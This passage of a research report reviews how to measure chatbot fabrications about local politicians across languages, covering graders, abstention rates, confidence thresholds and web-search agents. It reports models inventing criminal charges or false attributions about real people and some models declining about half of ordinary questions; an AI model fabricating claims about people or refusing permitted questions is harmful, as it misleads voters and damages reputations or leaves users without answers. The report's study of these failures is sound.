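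Local newspapers cover what the official records don't, but they make mistakes and copy each other. For a disputed fact, it's reasonable to require two reports that don't rely on the same press release. The researcher also needs equally good records for Ohio. If the researcher checks deputies' biographies against a regional newspaper archive and representatives' biographies against Wikipedia, the comparison will be unfair in the opposite direction.

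Even with better records, some statements will remain unresolved, so the grader needs three verdicts: supported, contradicted and not found. Dropping the "not found" statements would be a serious mistake, because many fabrications will be among them. An ordinary error, such as a wrong birth year, usually conflicts with a real record, but an invented scandal often doesn't, because newspapers don't report that somebody wasn't charged with a crime.

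Suppose a model makes 1,000 statements about deputies, of which the records support 600, contradict 150 and don't mention 250. Between 15% and 40% of the statements are false. To narrow this down, a local reporter could investigate a random 50 of the 250, by calling the court clerk or the assembly, for example. If 30 of them prove false, the best estimate is that 60% of the whole group is false:

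share of false statements = (150 + 250 × 0.6) ÷ 1,000 = 30%

### Thirty languages and no link with digital presence

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 11 openly available models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in 30 languages. Their paper, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, provides the best evidence against the natural expectation that models make up more in languages with less text online.

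The researchers had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions, each answerable from one of 25,685 Wikipedia articles in those languages. The models answered at length without seeing the articles. A separate detector then compared each answer with the article and marked the hallucinated tokens.

To build the detector, the researchers machine-translated about 30,000 English texts, in which the hallucinations were already marked, into all 30 languages. They then trained a version of Llama 3 on the result. To test its reliability, they had GPT-4 write answers in every language and deliberately insert errors. Human annotators also marked the errors in the Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish answers.

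The detector makes two kinds of mistake, and the researchers corrected for both. Its precision is the share of the tokens it flags that really are hallucinated, and its recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that it flags. Dividing by the length of the answers then makes long and short ones comparable:

estimated rate = (flagged tokens × precision) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

For example, suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. About 600 of the flags are correct, and these are three quarters of all the hallucinated tokens. The text therefore contains about 800 hallucinated tokens, a rate of 8%. This rate is a share of the text, unlike the hallucination rate used elsewhere in this report.

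The hallucination rate was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.83%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. It was highest in Hebrew, at 16.81%. Across the 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between the rate and either a language's share of Common Crawl or the size of its Wikipedia. Smaller models hallucinated more than larger ones overall.

Correcting for answer length changed the results. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total.

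Small Wikipedias tend to have shorter articles, and a detector that compares answers with a short article should flag more true statements as hallucinations. That would raise the measured rates for languages with little text. Even so, the researchers found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and how much text it has, which makes the finding stronger.

Other weaknesses could have hidden a real difference. Human annotators checked the detector in only five languages, all high-resource. Estimates based on their labels correlated well with estimates based on GPT-4's (0.83), but nobody made this comparison for Sindhi. If GPT-4's deliberate errors in Sindhi were easier to spot than the errors models really make, the detector's recall would look too high and the estimated rate would be too low.

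The correction also relies on precision being the same in the test answers and the real ones. But precision depends on how common hallucinations are, and they were probably more common in the test answers, which GPT-4 had deliberately filled with errors. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 30% of the test tokens are hallucinated, its precision on the test answers is 87%. Using that figure on real answers would turn a true rate of 8% in one language into an estimate of 12%, and a true rate of 16% in another into 19%. The second language's rate would appear to be about one and a half times the first's instead of twice as high. This could conceal a weak correlation, though probably not a strong one.

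The choice of topics matters most for the deputy. Every question came from an article of at least 2,000 characters in a Wikipedia with a reasonable amount of collaborative editing, which excludes most local public figures outside the English-speaking world. Each language also had its own set of articles, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier. In a small Wikipedia, the articles long enough to qualify may often be about countries, planets and famous people, which models can learn about from English text.

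The study is therefore good evidence that having little text in a language doesn't by itself make models fabricate a larger share of what they write. It doesn't test what happens when there is little text about a person. Min and colleagues' results on fame do test this, and they show that accuracy drops steeply for less famous people. The two findings are compatible, but the second is more relevant to a Portuguese-speaking deputy.

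### How well automatic graders work outside English

Even in English, the choice of grader can change a score considerably. PyPI lists two scores for the same GPT-4 biographies, 73.1% from an automatic grader based on ChatGPT and 59.9% from one based on LLaMA. The two graders ranked a dozen models in nearly the same order, so either would do for finding the best model. But a score for Brazilians from one grader can't be meaningfully compared with a score for Americans from the other.

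Graders also tend to accept statements that merely sound likely. When Shafayat and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to judge facts without any source, it overstated the scores by about 28 percentage points on average across eight languages. Giving it Wikipedia passages reduced this to about 17 points. Only combining a similar grader with a program that tests how well the passages predict each word of the statement brought the average error below one point.

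Min and colleagues report that a grader that had retrieved passages accepted the statement "Samuel Oboh is Nigerian", although the Wikipedia passage described him as a Canadian architect. The grader was apparently influenced by his name. This is worrying for a study of nationality, because the same stereotype that leads one model to invent a detail can lead another to approve it. A grader might accept that the deputy has a law degree for the same reason that the chatbot made it up.

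Ralethe and Buys (*Multi-Hall-SA*, 2026) measured how much worse models are at spotting false statements in four South African languages than in English. They took facts from government web pages that exist in both English and isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make a false version of each fact by changing one detail, such as a date, organisation, number or place. One false statement named the wrong government department as the issuer of identity documents. Four openly available models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged 3,500 statements per language, half of them false, without any reference text.

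The best model, Gemma 3, scored 86.4 in English, 78.1 in isiXhosa and 71.3 in Sepedi on F1, a measure out of 100 that combines precision and recall. In the South African languages, the models missed an average of 21.67% of the false statements they had caught in English, but rejected only 4.73% of the true ones they had accepted in English. A grader this lenient would make a chatbot answering in Sepedi look more truthful than it is, and could hide the gap a researcher was looking for.

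The models had the most trouble with wrong organisations and people. Giving the models relevant facts from a database with each statement reduced the gap between English and the other languages by 59.4% on average. Ralethe and Buys describe this as the best case, since a real search would sometimes return the wrong facts. The errors were also artificial, with a single change per statement, whereas real fabrications can be wrong in several ways at once.

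Some detectors look for signs of fabrication in the model's own behaviour, without using a reference source. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three of these in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One measures the model's internal activity as it answers. The other two ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

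On questions about capitals, the four models the researchers tested gave on average 58% fewer correct answers in Hindi than in English, and 66% fewer in Urdu. The detectors' scores fell much less. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, one version of the detector that reads internal activity scored 79 in English and about a tenth less in Hindi and Urdu. The models' internal activity apparently carried some sign of wrong answers, even in languages where most of their answers were wrong.

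This worked only when the detector was trained on examples in the same language. A version trained on English alone scored 80 in English but 52 to 56 in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training it on all five languages together solved most of the problem. Even a good detector of this kind can only suggest which statements about the deputy to check, because it has no information about her beyond what the model learned.

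Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. When they checked 750 answers by hand, this rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% of the time in the other languages. If it mostly goes wrong by rejecting unexpected spellings of a name, it would exaggerate the difference between English and Hindi by several points. The South African models erred in the other direction, so researchers can't apply the same correction to every grader.

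*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) reports more hallucination in Icelandic than in English for all five models tested, which seems at first to contradict the 30-language study. With Cogito-Llama-70B, the largest, 3% of English answers and 19% of Icelandic answers contained at least one hallucinated token. With the smallest model, the figures were 7% and 60%.

But they measured faithfulness, meaning whether a model sticks to the text it is given. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and counted anything in the reply that the passage didn't support. A model can fail this test without having any gap in its knowledge, and it can pass while repeating an error from the passage. The results matter for a chatbot that has just found an article about the deputy, but not for a closed-book test.

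The size of the Icelandic gap is also uncertain. Thoresen and Smart warn that their detector may flag too many correct tokens in languages with less training data. Models also split Icelandic words into more tokens than English words, which gives the detector more chances to flag something.

### Checking a grader with native speakers

A researcher who plans to grade thousands of statements automatically should have people grade some of them first. The sample should include both deputies and Ohio representatives, in both Portuguese and English, because the automatic grader can be reliable in one of these four groups and poor in another. It should also contain plenty of false statements. If a model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 has only about 20, too few to show what share of them the automatic grader misses.

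Two native speakers should judge each statement independently, without seeing the automatic grader's verdict. They need the same records and some knowledge of local politics, since a Portuguese speaker from Lisbon may not realise that a Brazilian deputy has no district. Ralethe and Buys used two annotators per language who were also fluent in English, and gave them five to ten examples of each kind of error beforehand. Min and colleagues hired freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Checking a deputy's career in gazettes and court registers would take longer and cost more.

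Raw agreement between two people can be misleading, because they will often agree by chance if most statements are true. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each mark 80% of statements as true, they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If they agree 92% of the time, kappa is 0.75. The South African annotators averaged a kappa of 0.83. A low kappa often results from an unclear question rather than a careless annotator. When the annotators for Min and colleagues disagreed, about 70% of the cases were debatable, such as whether Gerhard Fischer, who commercialised the metal detector, counts as an inventor. A third person can settle these cases, but if there are many, the researcher should rewrite the instructions and start again.

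The final human verdicts show how often the automatic grader catches false statements and how often it wrongly rejects true ones. The researcher can then correct the results for each group separately:

corrected share of false statements = (share rejected − wrong rejections) ÷ (catch rate − wrong rejections)

Suppose 30% of a model's statements are false in both English and Portuguese. The grader wrongly rejects 5% of true statements in both languages, but it catches 90% of false ones in English and only 70% in Portuguese. It will then reject 30.5% of the English statements and 24.5% of the Portuguese ones, so the model will look 6 percentage points more truthful in Portuguese. The formula corrects both figures to 30%. The grader's two error rates are calculated separately, one on true statements and the other on false ones, so unlike precision, they don't change just because the model makes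 fewer errors in one group.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample used to measure the catch rate. If the grader catches 70 of 100 false Portuguese statements, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, and the corrected share of false statements would range from about 26% to 35%. If the grader catches far less than 70% of the false statements in one language, it's better to replace the grader or have people grade that language.

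## Measuring whether models admit what they do not know

The researcher has to count abstentions as well as errors, because even an accurate count of false statements doesn't show whether a model knew less about the deputies than about the Ohioans or was less careful about them.

### Three figures from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about anglophone public figures and 100 about local ones, with these invented results:

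| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglophone figures | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Local figures | 15 | 45 | 40 |

Besides the hallucination rate, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model guessed, two other figures summarise each row:

fabrications per question = wrong ÷ all questions

accuracy among attempted answers = right ÷ (right + wrong)

| | Anglophone figures | Local figures |
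|---|---|---|
| Fabrications per question | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 57% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 53% |

The number of fabrications per question rises by half from anglophone to local figures, and a voter can trust an answer about a local figure much less. That number is an upper limit, because some of the wrong answers will be ordinary errors. The model is about as cautious with local figures, even though it can answer fewer questions about them. It couldn't answer 60 questions about the anglophone figures and 85 about the local ones, and it guessed on about half of each, so the hallucination rate hardly changes.

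If the hallucination rate had stayed at 50%, the model would have given 42.5 wrong answers about local figures. So 12.5 of the 15 extra errors come from knowing less and 2.5 from guessing more often. Those 2.5 may be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 8 percentage points.

The rise in abstentions from 30 to 40 does not by itself show that the model was more cautious, because there were also many more questions it could not answer correctly. The net score that Jackson and colleagues use, right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, would fall from 10 to −30. This score describes how useful the model is, but does not separate its knowledge from its caution. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested in 2025.

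Lucky guesses can distort the hallucination rate too. Suppose a model does not know the party of 60 Ohio representatives and 60 Brazilian deputies, and guesses for half of each group. Nearly all the Ohioans belong to one of two parties, so about 15 of the 30 guesses will be right. Brazil has more than twenty parties, so perhaps 3 will be. The hallucination rate would be 33% for Ohio and 47% for Brazil, although the model guessed equally often. Hard-to-guess facts on the question list, such as dates of birth, therefore measure caution better.

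### Abstentions that contain false statements

A reply can begin with "I don't know" and still say something false. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, includes a manual check of 64 abstentions. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 replies contained something wrong or invented. A chatbot might say that it has no information about a deputy but then falsely claim that her assembly abolished its water committee in 2021. A grader that stops reading after the first clause would record an abstention. Graders need a separate written rule for evasive answers, which also complicate election audits.

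Declining too often is also a fault. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. A model that declined this often when asked about the deputy would rarely harm her reputation, but it would be of little use to her voters. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline. For the deputy, that might be the assembly's website.

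### Rates for current models

"Hallucination rate" can refer to very different measures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% about three hours later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model's rate at 51% that month, so the two companies must be measuring different things. Artificial Analysis's formula, which comes from Jackson and colleagues, is close to the one used here.

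These are its results from autumn 2026. The two OpenAI figures come from an older set of questions, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* has since dropped the ones that had become too easy:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Command A+ | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra (older questions) | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older questions) | 92% |

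The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 is calculated from its accuracy and its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). It answered 68% of questions correctly, the highest share of any model, and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22%, which is 69% of the questions it didn't get right. The same arithmetic suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% and wrong on only 5%, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many wrong answers even though it also gave more correct ones.

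A model that answers few questions correctly doesn't necessarily guess often. In the 2025 version of the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Haiku therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49.

If these rates applied to public figures, the choice of model could matter more than the deputy's nationality. In the example above, the model couldn't answer 60 questions about anglophone figures and 85 about local ones. At a rate of 4%, it would make two or three false statements about each group. At 69%, it would make about 41 about the anglophone figures and 59 about the local ones.

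The rates probably don't apply directly to local public figures, though. The questions cover fields such as law, health, business and software. In the original version, Jackson and colleagues also told models to answer only if they were confident, and that abstaining was better than being wrong. Voters don't add that to their questions, so a chatbot may guess more often for them. A researcher could ask the questions with and without that instruction.

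### A familiar name without the facts

As described earlier, a familiar name can switch off a model's default refusal, which gives a reason to expect trouble with people like the deputy. The strength of that reason depends on what the experiments tested.

Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity signals by asking two small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The best signals worked across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated the familiar signal, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unfamiliar one.

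A rare Latin spelling of a politician's name could have the same effect. The model would seem more cautious about Indian politicians when it had only failed to recognise their names.

But Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between known and unknown. That was a sensible way to find clear signals, but it removed names like the deputy's. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a model only partly recognizes a name.

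Lindsey and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on this. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it didn't recognise, and it said it couldn't find a record of him. When they strengthened the signals for a known answer, it named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. The model also credited the researcher Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper. Several of the same signals were already active for his name, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan's. When the team suppressed them far enough, the model declined to name a paper.

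So partial recognition seems to have been enough for the model to guess. However, this evidence comes from one name in one older model, and one intervention, strengthening the "unknown name" signal, failed to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that measured behaviour rather than internal signals, using 350 short questions about art, research papers, geography, history and science. For art and papers, it used the same question templates for real but little-known items and for invented ones. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the Indian painter Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents a work by Aisha K. Belmonte, who doesn't exist. The little-known papers had fewer than 50 citations, and one had six.

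The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed wrongly more often on the real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items leave no consistent trace in the training text, while little-known ones leave some. Little-known items would then put the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where a guess has some chance of being right. They offer this as a hypothesis, and the experiment included no famous artworks or papers for comparison.

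More reasoning helped some models and not others. GPT-5.2 abstained much more in its "thinking" mode, especially on little-known items, whereas DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. A study of politicians should therefore record which mode each model used.

The questions were about artworks and papers, not people, but the result still supports keeping real politicians on the list alongside invented ones. Bang and colleagues noticed that models often recognise names they generated themselves as fake, which is another reason to take the invented politicians' names from official registers.

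The number of false statements about a person depends on both knowledge and care:

false statements = questions the model cannot answer × hallucination rate

Here is how that might work for 100 questions each, with invented numbers:

| | Questions it can't answer | Hallucination rate | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented deputy | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Real deputy | 80 | 60% | 48 |
| President | 5 | 80% | 4 |

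In this example, the model is least careful about the president, whose name is the most familiar, but it makes few false statements about him because it rarely lacks a fact. The deputy fares worst because the model recognises her name but lacks most of the facts about her. If real models behave like this, they might have a lower hallucination rate for deputies than for United States senators and still make many more false statements about the deputies. A researcher should report the rate separately for invented people and for each band of the documentation score, since an overall average would hide this pattern.

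### Caution in other languages

A model might recognise that it lacks a fact when someone asks in English but not in Portuguese or Swahili. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of difference in the internal activity of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They used questions with true and false premises, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", in English and seven Asian languages. They trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds apart from the model's activity as it read each question.

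A classifier trained on English was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer, at the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where transfer worked best. Such gaps mostly closed after a simple mathematical adjustment to align the languages. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with true and false statements in eight languages, including Portuguese, and with questions about real and invented things. The internal sign that something is wrong with a question therefore seems largely shared across languages. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* also found different responses to known and unknown names in Arabic, but it used only three pairs.

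These results appear to conflict with those of Datta and colleagues, whose English-trained detector barely beat guessing in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. But that detector was meant to detect wrong answers, while Xiao and colleagues were mostly detecting flawed questions, and the ability to detect those may transfer more easily between languages.

The next three studies measure what happens when a program uses a model's confidence to decide whether to accept its answer. None of them tests models on questions about people, and in the first two the models choose from a list of options, which is very different from writing about a politician. The studies are still relevant because a chatbot that declines to answer must do something similar, and a level of caution that developers set using English may not suit other languages.

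Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 openly available models in 14 languages in November 2026. The tasks included general knowledge, reading comprehension and recognising harmful requests. For each model, they found the lowest confidence threshold at which the answers it accepted in English were 95% correct, and applied the same threshold to the same questions in other languages. Portuguese wasn't among them, so Spanish is the nearest guide:

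| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 points | −0.9 points | 93.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 points | −2.9 points | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 points | −1.8 points | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, even though the threshold rejected more answers than in English. Raising the threshold enough to restore 95% accuracy would have reduced the share of Tamil answers accepted to 60%, compared with 85% in English.

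Knowledge questions, the closest to questions about a deputy's career, had a larger gap. Accuracy on them fell by an average of 6.5 points and confidence fell by 3.3. The gap also depended on the underlying model. In Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, and all the others lost less than 6. Du and colleagues also found almost no loss on items translated by a language model, but a loss of 4.1 points on items translated by people. On two of the tests, they compared both translations of the same items, and the model's translations were easier every time. A researcher who had a chatbot translate the questions about the deputy could miss a real difference.

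In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (October 2026), Yao, Zhou and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem. They gave 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to commercial systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, and accepted an answer only if the system's confidence was at least 0.9. OpenAI's system correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in both English and Swahili, but its confidence was 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili, so the threshold rejected the correct Swahili answer.

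When a system was right in both English and another language, its English answer passed the confidence threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's system passed the threshold on 59% of English requests and 36% of Swahili ones. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers that passed were wrong.

Differences in task difficulty can reconcile the two studies. In both, models were less confident outside English. Recognising a simple request is fairly easy, so many of the less confident answers were still correct and the threshold rejected them needlessly. When Yao and colleagues tried a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, as many as 29% of accepted answers were wrong in Urdu, the worst case. Questions about a deputy's career are probably more like the harder task, though nobody has measured this. A Swahili speaker could easily get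 both more unnecessary refusals and more false answers than an English speaker. The effect would probably be small in Portuguese, judging by the results for Spanish.

A third approach is to ask the same question in several languages and check whether the answers agree. In *MKA* (Duwal, 2025), a program translates each question into six other languages, gives all the versions to a model and translates the answers back. It then picks the answer most similar to the rest, or abstains if the answers don't agree closely enough.

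Duwal tried this on 200 multiple-choice questions in each of six languages, with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The best score improved by 71% in Bengali, 20% in Swahili and 16% in English, but fell by 25% in Yoruba and 12% in Japanese. Poor translation may explain the Yoruba result.

The Bengali gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get part of it by declining questions at random. The best score without the method was 24.5%, about what random guessing among four options would achieve. The scoring also gives credit for declining a question the model would have got wrong, which a model that always answers can't earn. If a model with 24.5% accuracy declined a random quarter of the questions, its score would rise to about 28%. The method reached 42%, well above that.

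If a model names three different parties for the deputy in Portuguese, Spanish and English, it is probably guessing. Matching answers are weaker evidence that it knows, because it may make the same stereotyped guess in every language, for example that she has a law degree. Comparing languages can also mislead in a way particular to local figures. If the model has learned her committee post only from Portuguese articles, wrong answers in the other languages could outnumber the right one.

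### Developers' rules on real people

Chatbots sometimes abstain for reasons other than missing knowledge. A chatbot may decline to discuss the deputy's legal history because its developer instructed it to be careful with real people, and some products block particular names outright. Ferrando and colleagues count a reply as a "knowledge refusal" only when the model gives a reason such as lack of information, and exclude refusals on safety grounds. A study of politicians should record the two kinds of refusal separately, because otherwise a model with a strict privacy rule would seem good at recognizing what it does not know.

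Developers have taken different approaches to the risk of fabrication. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave, ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one. That version, from May 2024, also told models to withhold private information about people but allowed public information about officials, such as an office telephone number. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from July 2024, said that when the model was asked about a person so obscure that the information was unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet, it should end its answer with a warning that it might hallucinate. Google relied on training for Gemma 2. As Ferrando and colleagues note, its technical report says that including examples that encourage refusals improved factual accuracy.

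Of these, OpenAI's ranking fits the deputy's problem best, because it treats a confident false statement as the worst result. Anthropic's warning would have left an invented charge on the screen with a caveat below it. The warning might not have appeared at all, because the rule covered only the most obscure subjects and about 90 independent texts mention the deputy. Privacy rules are for true information that someone could misuse, so they don't directly prevent a model from inventing a conviction. They could also make a model less likely to discuss the deputy than a senator, if it doesn't classify her as a public official. Developers revise these rules often, so a study should record which version applied on the day of the test.

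### Questions that presuppose a scandal

Loaded questions such as "What was she convicted of?" can test a model's caution, though they don't belong in an ordinary test of knowledge. In ordinary text, the usual reply to such a question is the name of a crime. To answer well, the model has to reject the premise, even though it may have no information about the deputy's legal history.

There is little direct evidence on loaded questions about local politicians, but the false-premise questions that Xiao and colleagues used are similar in form. These are the shares that two Qwen2.5 models handled correctly, first as asked and then with a hint that the premise might be false:

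| Language | 7B model | 7B with hint | 72B model | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| Malay | 19.0% | 37.4% | 55.8% | 73.5% |
| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The larger model did about as well in Vietnamese and Malay as in English, and much worse in Khmer and Lao. This suggests that how well a model handles a language matters more than whether the language is English. The hint helped in every case, so the models had been accepting some premises they were able to question. But the comparison included only false premises, and a model told to be suspicious may also reject true ones.

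A researcher can include politicians with real convictions, so that a model that denies every accusation loses marks. The researcher should ask three questions about each person: "What is she known for?", "Has she ever been convicted of a crime?" and "What was she convicted of?" If the model invents a crime only in response to the third, the wording is largely to blame. If it invents crimes more often for deputies from a non-English-speaking country than for equally documented Ohio representatives, with the questions in the same language, that would be evidence that the country itself makes a difference.

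For these questions, the grader also needs an extra category for replies such as "I can find no record of a conviction". This reply corrects the user, so it isn't quite an abstention, but it claims less than "She has never been convicted", which the model may have no basis for saying. Grading both replies as right would reward a model for confidently clearing someone it has no information about.

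A chatbot can also introduce a false premise itself. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with each model and found that 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later ones. If a chatbot invents a charge against the deputy and the voter asks what happened at the trial, the voter's question presupposes the invented charge. The researcher should therefore test some follow-up questions and count repeated charges separately from new ones.

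## Testing chatbots that search the web

A chatbot that searches the web turns a voter's question about a local deputy into a search query, fetches some pages and writes an answer from them. If one of those pages is a regional newspaper's profile of the deputy, the answer may be right even if the underlying model has no information about her. But each of these steps can fail, and some of the resulting errors never occur when a model is tested without search.

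### How search changes the errors

The search can miss the right page. A regional newspaper may have a paywall, or the chatbot may search in English for a woman who appears only on Portuguese-language pages. The chatbot then has to abstain or guess, much as it would without searching.

A chatbot can also find the right page and misread it. An article might say that prosecutors questioned the deputy as a witness about school-meal money, and the chatbot might report that they charged her. If the search instead returns a page about the former mayor with the same name, the chatbot may attribute his conviction to her.

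False attribution may be the most harmful error for a politician. The chatbot makes a false statement and cites a real newspaper that never printed it. The citation makes the statement more believable, and the newspaper's reputation suffers along with the politician's.

Sometimes the page a chatbot finds is false. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026) reports on a Washington Post investigation that found fictional races and misidentified candidates in voter guides written by chatbots. Some of the chatbots had repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites. If one model invents a charge against the deputy and a website publishes it, a second model can find the page and repeat the charge. By the definitions used here, the first model fabricated the charge, while the second made an ordinary error because it had a source. For the same reason, more caution in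 the second model wouldn't necessarily help, though the damage to the deputy is the same.

Search makes it easier to tell these cases apart. When a chatbot lists the pages it used, a researcher can check whether any of them supports the statement. This isn't conclusive, because the chatbot may also have drawn on its training.

A simple formula shows how a gap between countries can arise from the search alone:

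share of false answers = (pages found × misreadings) + (pages not found × wrong guesses)

Suppose a chatbot finds a useful page for 90% of questions about an Ohio representative and 60% of questions about the deputy. It misreads 5% of the pages it finds, and guesses wrongly half the time when it finds nothing. It will then give false answers to 9.5% of questions about the representative and 23% of questions about the deputy, even though it misreads pages and guesses wrongly at the same rates for both. The difference comes from how much of the deputy's coverage the search can reach, which may be far less than what people have written about her.

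### Four hundred politicians and an agent

*PolitNuggets*, the most detailed comparison of this kind, tests whether models can reconstruct political careers from the web. It uses random samples of 200 United States legislators, including senators, and 200 non-American cabinet ministers from WhoGov, a database of more than 58,000 people who served in cabinets between 1966 and 2023.

The models worked as agents that chose each next search themselves. A supervisor component kept a list of gaps in the biography, and a searcher component looked for pages and saved useful passages. The agent gave up on a gap after three attempts. At the end, another component turned the saved passages into a dated list of schools, posts, party memberships and relatives. For Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister, the agent searched in Norwegian and found the names of his schools in the newspaper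 VG.

Nobody had a complete record of these careers to grade against, so the benchmark built one from what the agents found. When an agent proposed a fact, another model, GPT-5-mini, checked whether the agent's saved passages supported it. If they did, the benchmark added the fact to the record. It then scored every agent against the final record. Only facts missing from the person's Wikipedia page counted.

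Precision here is the share of an agent's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the recorded facts that the agent found. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

To count as correct, a statement about a post had to give the right role, organisation and years. In each cell below, the first figure is for the Americans and the second for the ministers. The benchmark averages each score over people, so the F1 scores can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

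| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4-Fast, given the Wikipedia page | 0.890 / 0.872 | 0.703 / 0.620 | 0.768 / 0.712 |
| Grok-4-Fast, given only the name | 0.898 / 0.864 | 0.691 / 0.614 | 0.766 / 0.708 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the Wikipedia page | 0.896 / 0.867 | 0.529 / 0.579 | 0.638 / 0.679 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the name | 0.841 / 0.813 | 0.580 / 0.513 | 0.671 / 0.618 |
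| Gemini Deep Research, given the Wikipedia page | 0.912 / 0.892 | 0.678 / 0.577 | 0.778 / 0.701 |
| Qwen-3 225B, given the Wikipedia page | 0.816 / 0.760 | 0.383 / 0.310 | 0.499 / 0.440 |
| Qwen-3 80B, given the Wikipedia page | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.389 / 0.276 | 0.510 / 0.412 |

The chatbots scored higher on the Americans in six of the seven settings. Grok's gap of 5.6 points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 9.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better on the ministers when it started from their Wikipedia pages. That reversal could be due to chance on this measure, but it was larger and statistically significant on a stricter measure that also required exact titles and months. The paper's introduction mentions drops of up to about 40% for non-Americans, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where the largest relative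 drop in F1 is 19%.

The agents mostly failed by leaving facts out. Grok missed about 30% of the recorded facts about Americans and 38% of those about ministers, while 11% of its statements about Americans and 13% of those about ministers were wrong. The judge marked 32 of the 33 entries in Grok's biography of Solheim as fully supported, but the biography missed 8 of the 36 facts in the record. (One of the 32 was an empty entry for a sibling, so the judge also made mistakes.) Not all the wrong statements were fabrications, since a real post with the wrong starting year counted as wrong.

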